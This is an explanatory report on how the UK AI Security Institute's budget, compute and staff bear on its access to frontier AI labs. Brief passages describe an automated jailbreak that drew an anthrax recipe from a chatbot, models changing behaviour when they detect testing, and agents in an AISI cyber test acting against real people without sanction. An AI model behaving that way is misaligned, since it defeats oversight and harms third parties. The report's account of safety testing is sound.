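# How budget, compute and in-house expertise shape the UK AI Security Institute's standing with frontier labs

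## What is the AI Security Institute, and what counts as standing with a lab?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government that tests the most advanced AI models, often before their public release. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The models come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No law requires these companies to share anything with AISI, but they have done so. They may have been persuaded by AISI's money, computing power and technical staff, or they may have had quite different reasons.

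"Frontier" is a loosely defined term. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, notes that the term is disputed and uses it for AI at the cutting edge. In practice, it covers a handful of firms, most of them American.

Testing a model early matters because release is hard to undo. If a new model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network, it is better to learn this before millions of people have it. In 2023 the department complained that most testing of advanced models happened inside the companies, to no common standard, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It also argued that only governments can test for threats to national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. This slightly overstates the case, since labs do test whether their models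 can help with weapons, but a company cannot easily find out what a state's weapons scientists know.

In pre-deployment testing, testers examine a model before the lab releases it. They set it tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and record how far it gets. They also try to defeat its safeguards, the measures a lab adds to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do is called red-teaming. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes four AISI experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. It refused when they asked directly, but they then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. AISI passes what it finds to the company.

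A safety institute is a government body that does this kind of work, usually without power to regulate. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar organisations in ten other countries. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The founding paper gave the British institute two jobs besides testing: doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public that competition law and trade secrets would otherwise keep them from sharing.

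### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. That year Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. Sunak later recalled in an interview carried by The Star that the pace of development had surprised "even them". The labs pledged to give the taskforce priority access. In November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent institute.

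A Labour government renamed the institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a notice of the change from the trade body ADS, quotes Kyle as promising that the institute's work "won't change". The work did change somewhat, because the same announcement ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, and the founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the institute's early priorities. Most of the remaining subjects were ones on which a state has knowledge that a lab lacks.

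On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it was breaking up AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and the cabinet. In August Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. Henry de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). AISI described both as its directors when it published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November.

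Both have earlier ties to the institute. De Zoete advised the prime minister on AI until July 2024 and led the work on the Bletchley summit and the institute's creation, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Burnikell was head of safety in the original taskforce, according to the government biography *Nate Burnikell*.

None of these changes gave AISI any authority over the labs. The founding paper described the institute as "not a regulator" and gave it no responsibility for release decisions. It does not certify models as safe, and its evaluations have no pass mark. It cannot compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November, lists ten gaps in British arrangements for AI. The lack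 of statutory powers for model access is second on the list, and the lack of a power to stop is seventh.

The government may be moving to close the first of these. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that ministers proposed in October for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The bill was still not law on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to a committee of MPs about AI. The accompanying announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is worded as a request, saying that Burnham "asked" the companies to be transparent and was "offering" them AISI's expertise.

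### What standing consists of

A tester's standing with a lab is its ability to get early and deep access, have its findings heard, and get the lab to make changes because of them. Standing is easier to claim than to measure, so it helps to break it into things that an outsider could in principle check.

Timing is the simplest sign of standing. A tester who receives a model two months before release can design new tests and repeat them, while one who gets it two days before can run only the tests it already has. But the release date is becoming a less useful marker. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public, for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI published findings on it six days later, which would ordinarily count as early, but there was no public release to measure against. Labs also use new models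 internally before release. De Zoete and Burnikell warned in a letter, which Burnham quoted to the MPs, that companies are now using AI to build their next models. If much of the danger arises at that stage, access just before release comes late.

Depth of access is how much of a model a tester may use or inspect. The steps run roughly as follows:

1. **The public version.** Anyone with an account can test this, safeguards included, so it takes no standing at all.
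2. **The same model before release, with its safeguards on.** A tester can find out how well the protections hold while the lab still has time to mend them.
3. **A version with safeguards off, wholly or in part.** A model that refuses to answer may still know the answer, and someone may later find a way past the refusal. Removing the safeguards lets the tester measure the ability underneath. AISI works at this step. In the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of August 2026, it explained that its cyber tests give models the open internet and disable some safety filters.
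4. **Reasoning traces.** These are the working notes that many models write on the way to an answer, which labs often hide from customers or show only in summary. They can help a tester judge whether a model has recognised that it is in a test and changed its behaviour, a question AISI studies.
5. **Internal documents and staff.** Here a tester learns how the lab trained the model, what its own tests found and how its safeguards work.

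The order is not strict, since a lab could share documents and still refuse the traces. Accounts of how much access AISI has also conflict. AISI claimed on its website in mid-2026 to have "privileged access" to the labs' development approaches, while The Star reported in the same period that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if the labs tell AISI how they manage risk but withhold their training methods, which are their most valuable secrets. The newspaper's version deserves more weight on this point because AISI has an interest in sounding well connected. Burnham suggested a further step to the MPs, that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", which implies that this is not yet the normal arrangement.

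Freedom to publish matters because a finding that only the lab sees puts no outside pressure on it. AISI publishes a good deal, but it also keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this secrecy protects the public from information that could help someone cause harm, and how much protects companies from embarrassment. In the transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne did not name the evaluator, and his remark is an MP's allegation rather than a documented case. Still, it suggests checking any testing agreement for who reads the draft first and whether they can remove material.

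The last part of standing is whether the lab acts on what the tester finds. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and "report something back to us". This is good evidence that labs listen, though it is AISI's own account. Fixes are also the easiest change for a lab to make. Repairing a safeguard takes some engineering time, whereas delaying a release or withdrawing a model means losing revenue and perhaps the lead over a rival. A tester whose findings lead only to repairs has less standing than one whose findings can delay a release. Some repairs would also have happened without AISI, because the lab's own staff had found the same flaw.

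One of these four parts of standing can increase without the others. A tester might even give up some of one to get more of another, by accepting limits on publication in return for a version of the model without safeguards. Judging AISI's standing by access alone is therefore risky.

### Why might a lab say yes?

AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, but that fact alone doesn't establish why. Anthropic may have thought AISI's testers were the best available, it may have wanted to please a friendly government, or the US government may have been willing to allow access only to the British. There are at least five possible explanations, and choosing between them requires cases where they predict different things.

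Technical credibility is the labs' belief, based on a tester's people and past work, that its findings are sound and useful. It differs from technical capacity, which is the money, compute, staff and tools a body has for testing and research. Capacity is supposed to produce credibility, which then produces access. If so, access should deepen after good work and lag behind hiring. Better-equipped institutes should get more access than weaker ones with the same legal position, and a skilled private evaluator without state backing should get nearly as much as AISI. Mistakes should also count against a tester. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. If labs grant AISI access because they think it is competent, they should at least have asked hard questions about this. But access also helps a tester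 attract and train good staff, so a strong team with deep access is little evidence that capacity led to access unless it is clear which came first.

AISI has no legal powers, but a company may also cooperate voluntarily to avoid being compelled by law later, and the institute's founding paper said that its work would inform future regulation. If this motive matters, cooperation should improve as a bill approaches and weaken when ministers drop it. Bodies that already hold legal powers should also obtain more than AISI does, so the natural comparison is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. But the motive is hard to identify, because a lab yielding to an unspoken threat looks just like one acting out of goodwill.

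Political relationships between leaders clearly play a part. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before addressing the MPs. On the day of the renaming in 2025, the government also announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services and science, and Amodei promised to keep working with AISI. If such ties explain AISI's access, it should follow meetings and deals between leaders, and suffer when the leaders change. It seems doubtful that access depends entirely on a few personal friendships, since Sunak had left office and de Zoete was no longer the prime minister's adviser when Mythos arrived. Political ties could still explain access more broadly, because AISI kept its connection to Downing Street. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September, when she gave up both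 full-time posts, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The labs may simply find testing useful. "They actually strengthen their system with us," Davies said of the companies, and a lab can also point to a government test when dealing with customers and critics. This motive overlaps with credibility, since an unsound finding is no use to anyone, but the two would lead a lab to act differently when a finding is sound but unwelcome. A lab that deferred to AISI's judgement would accept the finding even then. A lab acting from self-interest would give AISI access where it supplies something the lab cannot make for itself, such as tests built on secret knowledge of weapons, and would limit access where the results might prevent a launch or reveal the lab's methods.

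Finally, AISI's access may depend on permission from the labs' home government. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days. A change in access would support this account if it followed a decision in Washington while AISI's staff, budget and record stayed the same. Permission can explain why access stopped and resumed, but not why the labs wanted to give AISI their models in the first place.

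## How do the institute's money and compute compare with the labs'?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is well funded for a government research team, but its budget is tiny beside those of the companies it tests. In mid-2026 it put its funding at £66 million per financial year. That summer, Anthropic spent more than this every day on infrastructure and compute, the processing power for training, running and studying AI models. The labs therefore can't respect AISI for having resources like their own, though its money may still buy something smaller and more specific that they want.

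### From the first £100 million to the 2026 Budget

The taskforce began in April 2023 with £100 million as start-up money rather than an annual budget, so the later figure of £66 million a year is not a cut. When the taskforce became an institute that November, the government promised to maintain its 2024–25 funding level each year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

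The next large sum came in June 2025, in the Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets several years ahead. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, AISI was to get £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan. The review set day-to-day budgets for three years from April 2026 and investment budgets for four. Spread over three years, £240 million is £80 million a year, and over four it is £60 million. AISI's own figure of £66 million falls between the two, though it may be an older figure that nobody has updated.

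In October 2026, four days before the Budget, the Treasury promised AISI "an additional £120 million" for testing new systems, research and developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) confirmed the amount on Budget day. Neither source specifies how many years the money covers. The Treasury did give a period for some other AI funding, such as £10 million "per year" for work on AI and jobs, and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists £23 million over three years for an AI Economics Institute.

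AISI's annual budget depends heavily on the missing dates. If it received the whole £120 million in one year, its budget would rise to £186 million, nearly three times the present level. If the money were spread over three years, the budget would be £106 million a year. The longer period seems more likely, because a research body would struggle to nearly triple its spending in a year and governments often announce multi-year totals.

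The government's larger headline figures are a poor guide to AISI's share. In November the Prime Minister's Office cited £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review. AISI gets £120 million of the £500 million, about a quarter. Most of the rest goes to other bodies and programmes, including £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £40 million for a unit to deal with AI agents that escape their operators' control. The £200 million is less than the £240 million reported for AISI alone, perhaps because the two figures cover different periods or kinds of spending.

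AISI gives some of its money out as grants. It says it can "mobilize" more than £15 million for outside researchers, though that figure may include other funders' contributions. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, one scheme is a £5 million Challenge Fund that offers up to £200,000 per project. That is enough for at least 25 projects. If AISI paid the full £15 million from its own budget in a single year, grants would take 23% of that year's budget. Spread over three years, they would take less than 8%, so most of the money would stay inside the institute in either case.

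These figures are what ministers promised or AISI advertised, and actual spending may differ, especially if AISI cannot hire as fast as it planned. Actual spending is hard to check because AISI was a directorate of its parent department, without separate accounts, and moved to the Cabinet Office in the middle of a financial year. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, "an eternity in AI", and asked for assurance that AISI would keep its momentum.

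### What the labs spend

Anthropic's spending is the easier of the two to establish because the company had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October. Reuters had already seen a draft, and *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) relays its figures for 2025, which put operating expenses at $12.65 billion. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of that, three times the 2024 figure.

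Growth then accelerated. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the October filing put this expense at $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. An amended filing in November added the third quarter. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives that quarter's expense as $9.863 billion, or about $107 million a day, which is more than the total for the first half of the year or for all of 2025.

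Anthropic can probably sustain its spending. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counted $131 billion on hand. It also has little choice, since Sacra puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026.

The best figures for OpenAI come from leaked accounts. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports, from audited documents Zitron saw, that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. OpenAI paid $10.59 billion of the 2025 amount to Microsoft, and Zitron thinks this was mostly for training models. The Financial Times obtained matching figures, which *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) summarises as $34 billion of total spending and about $19 billion for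 research and development. Because the two sets of figures agree, they are fairly reliable even without a public filing.

OpenAI's later numbers are forecasts. The company is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). A July presentation put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Five months earlier, OpenAI had given investors a target of around $600 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, though the two figures may not cover the same things. The 40% difference between them makes the forecast too uncertain to use in a ratio.

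### Working out the ratio

AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million.

| Spending | Amount | Multiple of AISI's £66 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure, 2025 | $7.3bn | 83 |
| OpenAI, research payments to Microsoft, 2025 | $10.6bn | 120 |
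| OpenAI, all research and development, 2025 | $19.2bn | 220 |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure, first nine months of 2026 at an annual rate | $25.1bn | 280 |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate | $39.5bn | 450 |

The new money will probably not stop the gap from widening. Anthropic spent 4.3 times as much on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. Even if the whole £120 million arrived in one year, AISI's budget would grow to only 2.8 times its current size, and Anthropic's spending at its nine-month rate would still be 100 times that budget.

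These figures overstate the gap, because the two sides are paying for different things. A lab's compute bill covers answering customers' questions as well as research, while AISI has no customers and trains no frontier models. The fair comparison would be with what each lab spends on testing its own models for danger, but none of these figures separates that out. For scale, 1% of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2025 would be $192 million, a little over twice AISI's annual budget. The £66 million also probably leaves out help that AISI gets from the rest of the state, such as supercomputer time and advice from intelligence agencies. But AISI has to spread its money over several labs' models and many research subjects.

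Anthropic could fund a second AISI with what it spends on compute in a single day, so it could buy more testing if that were all it wanted. AISI's budget can therefore affect its standing with the labs only by funding things a lab cannot buy for itself, such as tests built on state secrets.

### What AISI needs compute for

Most pre-deployment testing requires very little computing power from AISI. Frontier labs keep their best models closed, meaning the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stay on machines the labs control. AISI sends a prompt over the internet, and the lab's chips generate a response, which comes back as text. When the model acts as an agent in a simulated company network, AISI must also run the network and carry out the model's commands, but ordinary rented servers can do this.

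Under this arrangement, AISI depends on the lab throughout a test, because the lab has to reserve computing capacity for it and could slow or end the work by withdrawing it. Unless they agree otherwise, the lab may also be able to see the testers' questions, which is awkward when those draw on secret knowledge of weapons. A bigger British supercomputer would solve neither problem, because AISI still would not have the model's weights.

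AISI needs its own compute when it has a model's weights. The simplest case is an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Kimi K3, a very large one that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. If each takes one byte of memory, the model fills 2,800 gigabytes, and AISI would need 30 chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each just to load one copy. It could then test the model for as long as it liked without asking the developer.

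Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, needs much more memory. Testers use it to find out how easily someone could strip out a model's safeguards, or to plant a known fault and see whether their methods detect it. A common rule of thumb is that training all of a model's parameters takes 16 bytes of memory for each one, because the machine has to store the corrections it is making as well as the weights. For Kimi K3 that comes to 44,800 gigabytes, or about 470 chips. Researchers often avoid the expense by training a small set of extra parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. They can also fine-tune some closed models through a lab's own service, but then the lab decides what they may do.

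Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, has no such workaround. A researcher might record a network's internal activity while the model lies and while it tells the truth, and look for a pattern that separates the two. The text a model returns over the internet doesn't include that activity, so the researcher needs either the weights or a lab willing to run the experiment. AISI can use its own compute to develop such methods on open models, then offer them to labs for use on closed ones. This research is one way compute might improve AISI's standing, though slowly, by giving it tools that a lab has not built.

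### Access to the national supercomputers

For this work, AISI claims "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of compute in two public programmes. That figure is the value of the entire programmes, not AISI's own money or the value of the computing time it receives.

One of the programmes is the AI Research Resource, a network of supercomputers for researchers across the country. Civil Service World reported plans to expand its capacity twentyfold. Its best-known machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. The other programme aims to build an even larger supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers shelved that project in August 2024. They revived it in the June 2025 Spending Review with a pledge of up to £750 million, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. A large part of the £1.5 billion may therefore refer to machines that had not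 yet been built when AISI began to cite the figure.

The share of Isambard-AI that AISI uses does not seem to be public. "Priority" presumably means that AISI's jobs go ahead of other researchers' in the queue, which is useful for an urgent experiment but doesn't show how much computing AISI gets overall. Isambard-AI supplies about 48 million chip-hours if it runs all year. If AISI used a tenth of them, and a commercial supplier would charge $2.50 an hour for a similar chip, AISI would be getting about $12 million (£9 million) of computing a year, equal to 13% of its stated budget. At the same price, the whole machine for a year would be worth $119 million, about what Anthropic spent in 27 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

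A tenth of Isambard-AI is 545 chips, a few dozen more than are needed to fine-tune every parameter of Kimi K3. If AISI's share is close to that, its public compute is adequate for serious research on the largest open models, one or two experiments at a time. It is far too little to train a frontier model, but AISI has no plans to do that.

### What does one test campaign cost?

The example below shows what the institute would spend money on when a lab gives it a new model. The model prices are real, but the quantities and staff costs are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for four weeks of work on cyberattacks and safeguards.

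Labs charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Sacra lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at $10 per million tokens that the model reads and $50 per million that it writes. An agent working through a long task reads far more than it writes, because it rereads its earlier steps each time it acts. If one attempt at breaking into a simulated network took 10 million tokens of reading and half a million of writing, it would cost $100 plus $25, or $125. That is in the right range, since AISI put the median cost of one model's attempt at its hardest network at $168 in December 2026. At $125 each, two hundred attempts would cost $25,000.

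The safeguards team might send 50,000 automated prompts to look for ways past the model's refusals. At 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each, the prompts would cost $3,500. Model usage for the whole campaign would cost $28,500, or about £21,000.

People cost more. If each tester costs £3,000 a week, a guess that includes salary, pension and office costs, twelve testers cost £144,000 for four weeks. They choose the tasks, look for runs that failed for technical reasons, read the transcripts and argue with the lab about what the results mean.

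AISI also has to build the simulated network before the test begins. If six engineers take 20 weeks, at £3,000 each per week, and servers and outside specialists add £40,000, the network costs £400,000. AISI can reuse it, and using it for five campaigns would bring the cost to £80,000 per campaign.

| Part of the campaign | Cost if the network serves five campaigns | Cost if it serves only one |
| --- | --- | --- |
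| Model usage | £21,000 | £21,000 |
| Testers' time | £144,000 | £144,000 |
| Building the test environment | £80,000 | £400,000 |
| Total | £245,000 | £565,000 |

On these assumptions, AISI would run out of people long before it ran out of money. Its £66 million would cover about 270 campaigns at the lower price. Each campaign takes 72 person-weeks, including a fifth of the building time. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, and 100 people working 46 weeks a year could complete about 64 campaigns if they did nothing else. In practice, most of them also have research to do, and their skills differ, so someone who builds simulated networks would be little help in assessing a recipe for anthrax.

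Model usage would overtake the testers' time as the largest cost if each attempt cost more than about $950, nearly eight times the amount assumed here. That could happen if agents work for much longer on each task, but even quite large jobs are still cheap. Sacra describes a biology project in which about 950 of Anthropic's agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. At Fable 5.1's prices, an outside customer would have paid at least $2,100 and at most $10,500, depending on how much of the text the agents wrote rather than read.

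The building cost is more likely to rise. A simulated network is useful only while some models fail at it, so AISI has to build a harder one once every new model gets through. With models improving as quickly as they have in 2026, a network may last for one or two campaigns instead of five. AISI also cannot speed up the building by spending more once a model arrives. It can run 200 attempts at the same time if the lab provides the capacity, but it cannot build a convincing company network in a two-week testing window, so it has to start before it knows what access it will get.

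This gives some support to the idea that capacity matters for standing. A body without ready-made tests would learn little from two weeks with an unreleased model, and the lab would get little back. But the relevant capacity is good tests and the people who can build more of them. The extra £120 million will help if AISI can use it to hire such people, while spending the same amount on chips would make less difference to its testing.

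### Can a tester accept help from the labs?

The labs have begun to offer the British government resources of their own. On 24 October 2026 it announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million between them. The terms appear in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026):

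- OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme.
- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and dedicated technical support.

Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "will look to provide" access to its models, a weaker commitment with no sum attached.

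The £200 million equals about three years of AISI's stated budget, but as EconoTimes noted, it consists of resources and services, not cash. A credit lets the recipient use the giver's product without paying, and it costs the giver less than its face value. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense. At that ratio, £100 million of usage would cost Anthropic about £58 million, and probably less, because the expense also includes training new models. The credits also tie the recipient to the giver's models, since a scientist with £100 million of credit at OpenAI has a strong reason to build the laboratory's systems around OpenAI's products.

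None of this goes to AISI. The Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit that uses the companies' models to look for new diseases. Its job is not to judge whether those models are safe, so free credits are much like a discount on equipment.

Free credits from a lab would be more troubling for a tester. If AISI built its research programme around £100 million of free usage, a damaging report could put that programme at risk, and its managers would know this even if nobody threatened them. The pressure might affect only small choices, such as which tests to run first or how firmly to word a summary, and outsiders would find it very hard to detect. A defender of such help could answer that a tester has to use the lab's model anyway, and that waiving the fee gives it nothing of value beyond the test itself. This seems right for usage that goes entirely on testing the donor's own model,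 but less convincing for credits that the tester can spend on its other research.

The Biosecurity Lab could still affect AISI indirectly, through ministers. The Cabinet Office oversees AISI and announced the companies' contributions in the same month that ministers proposed their clause on inspecting AI companies. Relying on two labs for up to two-thirds of a flagship project's backing gives the government another reason to avoid a quarrel with them. Nothing public suggests that the contributions have influenced AISI's findings or the proposed powers. The published terms leave the most important detail unsettled, which is whether the companies could withdraw their support after a dispute.

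AISI can avoid depending on labs' credits quite cheaply. In the example above, model usage came to £21,000 out of £245,000, so AISI could pay the list price itself. It can't buy early access the same way, because an unreleased model has no list price. A lab that wanted to punish AISI for an unwelcome finding could withhold its next model instead of cancelling credits.

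## Who works there, and how does the government recruit and keep them?

AISI had about 200 staff in mid-2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to its June job advertisement, *Director AISI*. The others work on policy, operations, delivery and national security. In May, The Star reported roughly 100 employees, which probably counts only the technical staff. The number of technical staff limits AISI's testing more than money does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call these staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them with other work, such as funding outside research.

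### From one researcher to more than a hundred

In June 2023 the science department employed one researcher on frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), AISI's predecessor, reported in September that its combined years of experience had grown from three to more than 50 in 11 weeks. Its second progress report put the total at 150. Combined experience is an odd measure of growth, since one professor with a long career can add as much as several recent graduates.

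AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). The annual report of DSIT, its parent department at the time, lists over 100 technical staff for the year to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026). "Technical staff" may include kinds of engineer that "technical researchers" did not, so these figures support only a rough estimate that the team tripled in two years.

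The institute's size relative to the labs' own safety teams is less clear. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement for researchers that closed in September 2026, describes AISI as the world's largest team dedicated to understanding advanced AI risks. The June advertisement for a director claims only that AISI has the largest government technical team in the field. The narrower claim is easier to believe, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have safety teams and neither advertisement gives figures for them.

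### Who leads the science

AISI recruited most of its early scientific leaders from OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford. Geoffrey Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He became a research director at AISI and then its chief scientist. Yarin Gal, another research director, ran a machine learning group at Oxford and kept an associate professorship there. Chris Summerfield also came from Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team, according to AISI's *About* page.

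The directors came from government. The first, Oliver Ilott, had run the prime minister's domestic private office. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that his replacement, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, and suggests that his appointment would strengthen AISI's links with the intelligence agencies. Few of AISI's leaders therefore understood both the labs and the secret parts of the state.

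In 2026 Beaumont went back to GCHQ, Leung gave up her full-time posts, and by November AISI's *Careers* page listed Irving and Gal as former leaders. AISI had already planned a new structure. The June advertisements describe two equal heads: a director in charge of policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer in charge of the science. De Zoete became the director. In October AISI was still inviting expressions of interest from possible research directors.

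### Hiring outside the normal rules

Civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, which guards against ministers appointing their friends but can be slow. In 2024 AISI raised this problem with the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AISI wanted some of the most heavily recruited people in their fields, who expected to start work within a week of applying. That seems fast even for an AI company, but a candidate with several offers is unlikely to wait months for a government job.

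The law lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. For very senior posts, a department normally needs approval for each person. The Commission instead tried "class approvals" with AISI, agreeing in advance what kinds of role AISI could fill and how it would select people. AISI could then make several appointments within those limits without seeking approval for each one.

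In return, AISI had to put candidates through multiple technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on its appointments. The Commission began with a small number of posts, expanded the scheme after AISI improved its reporting, and has since extended it to other organisations. Irving (2026), an insider, likewise writes in *Reflections on AISI* that when an unusual way of working produces results, people in government tend to allow more of it.

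The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments AISI made using this freedom. The Commission learned of them between April and October 2025, and all are at or above the pay band for directors in the senior civil service. They include the heads of testing and alignment, but also software engineers and research engineers. AISI can therefore pay a good engineer as much as a director without first making them a manager. All 15 are temporary and approved for 24 months. The list leaves out anyone on lower pay and anyone whose name is confidential, so it does not show what share of the staff AISI hired this way.

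AISI also recruits through secondments, in which people work for it temporarily while remaining employed by another organisation. The taskforce used them from the start, bringing in the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to design tests of AI's effects on society. In 2024 AISI agreed to create secondment routes with its Canadian counterpart. A secondment can avoid the limits on government pay if the home employer keeps paying the salary, but the secondee then has to satisfy two organisations. None of the 15 highly paid appointments in 2025 was a secondment.

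AISI still puts applicants for technical jobs through a fairly long selection process. The red-team advertisement lists an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical assessment, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders, though some candidates may skip a stage.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but policy and operations staff have to meet the usual civil service nationality rules. In 2024 AISI announced an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there, although its 2026 job advertisements list only British locations.

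Security vetting is harder to speed up. Every recruit needs a criminal record check and basic clearance, and AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check. That check and the next level, Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, a higher level, usually requires ten years. A researcher who moves from San Francisco may therefore start work on an unreleased model quite soon but wait years to see the most secret intelligence about weapons. To build tests based on state secrets, AISI needs people from the labs to work with people who have high clearance, even when the two groups cannot share everything.

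### What AISI pays

AISI's technical researchers are paid outside even the government's special pay scale for digital and technology specialists. Their salary has two parts, a base and a "technical talent allowance". The allowance is ordinary pay, but AISI makes its pension contribution of 28.97% on the base alone. The 2026 job advertisements list five pay levels.

| Level | Base | Technical allowance | Salary | Employer's pension contribution |
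| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

At the top level, the allowance makes up almost half of the £145,000 salary. AISI doesn't pay pension contributions on the allowance, so its contributions come to £21,600 instead of about £42,000. This makes the allowance a relatively cheap way for the government to raise a recruit's monthly take-home pay.

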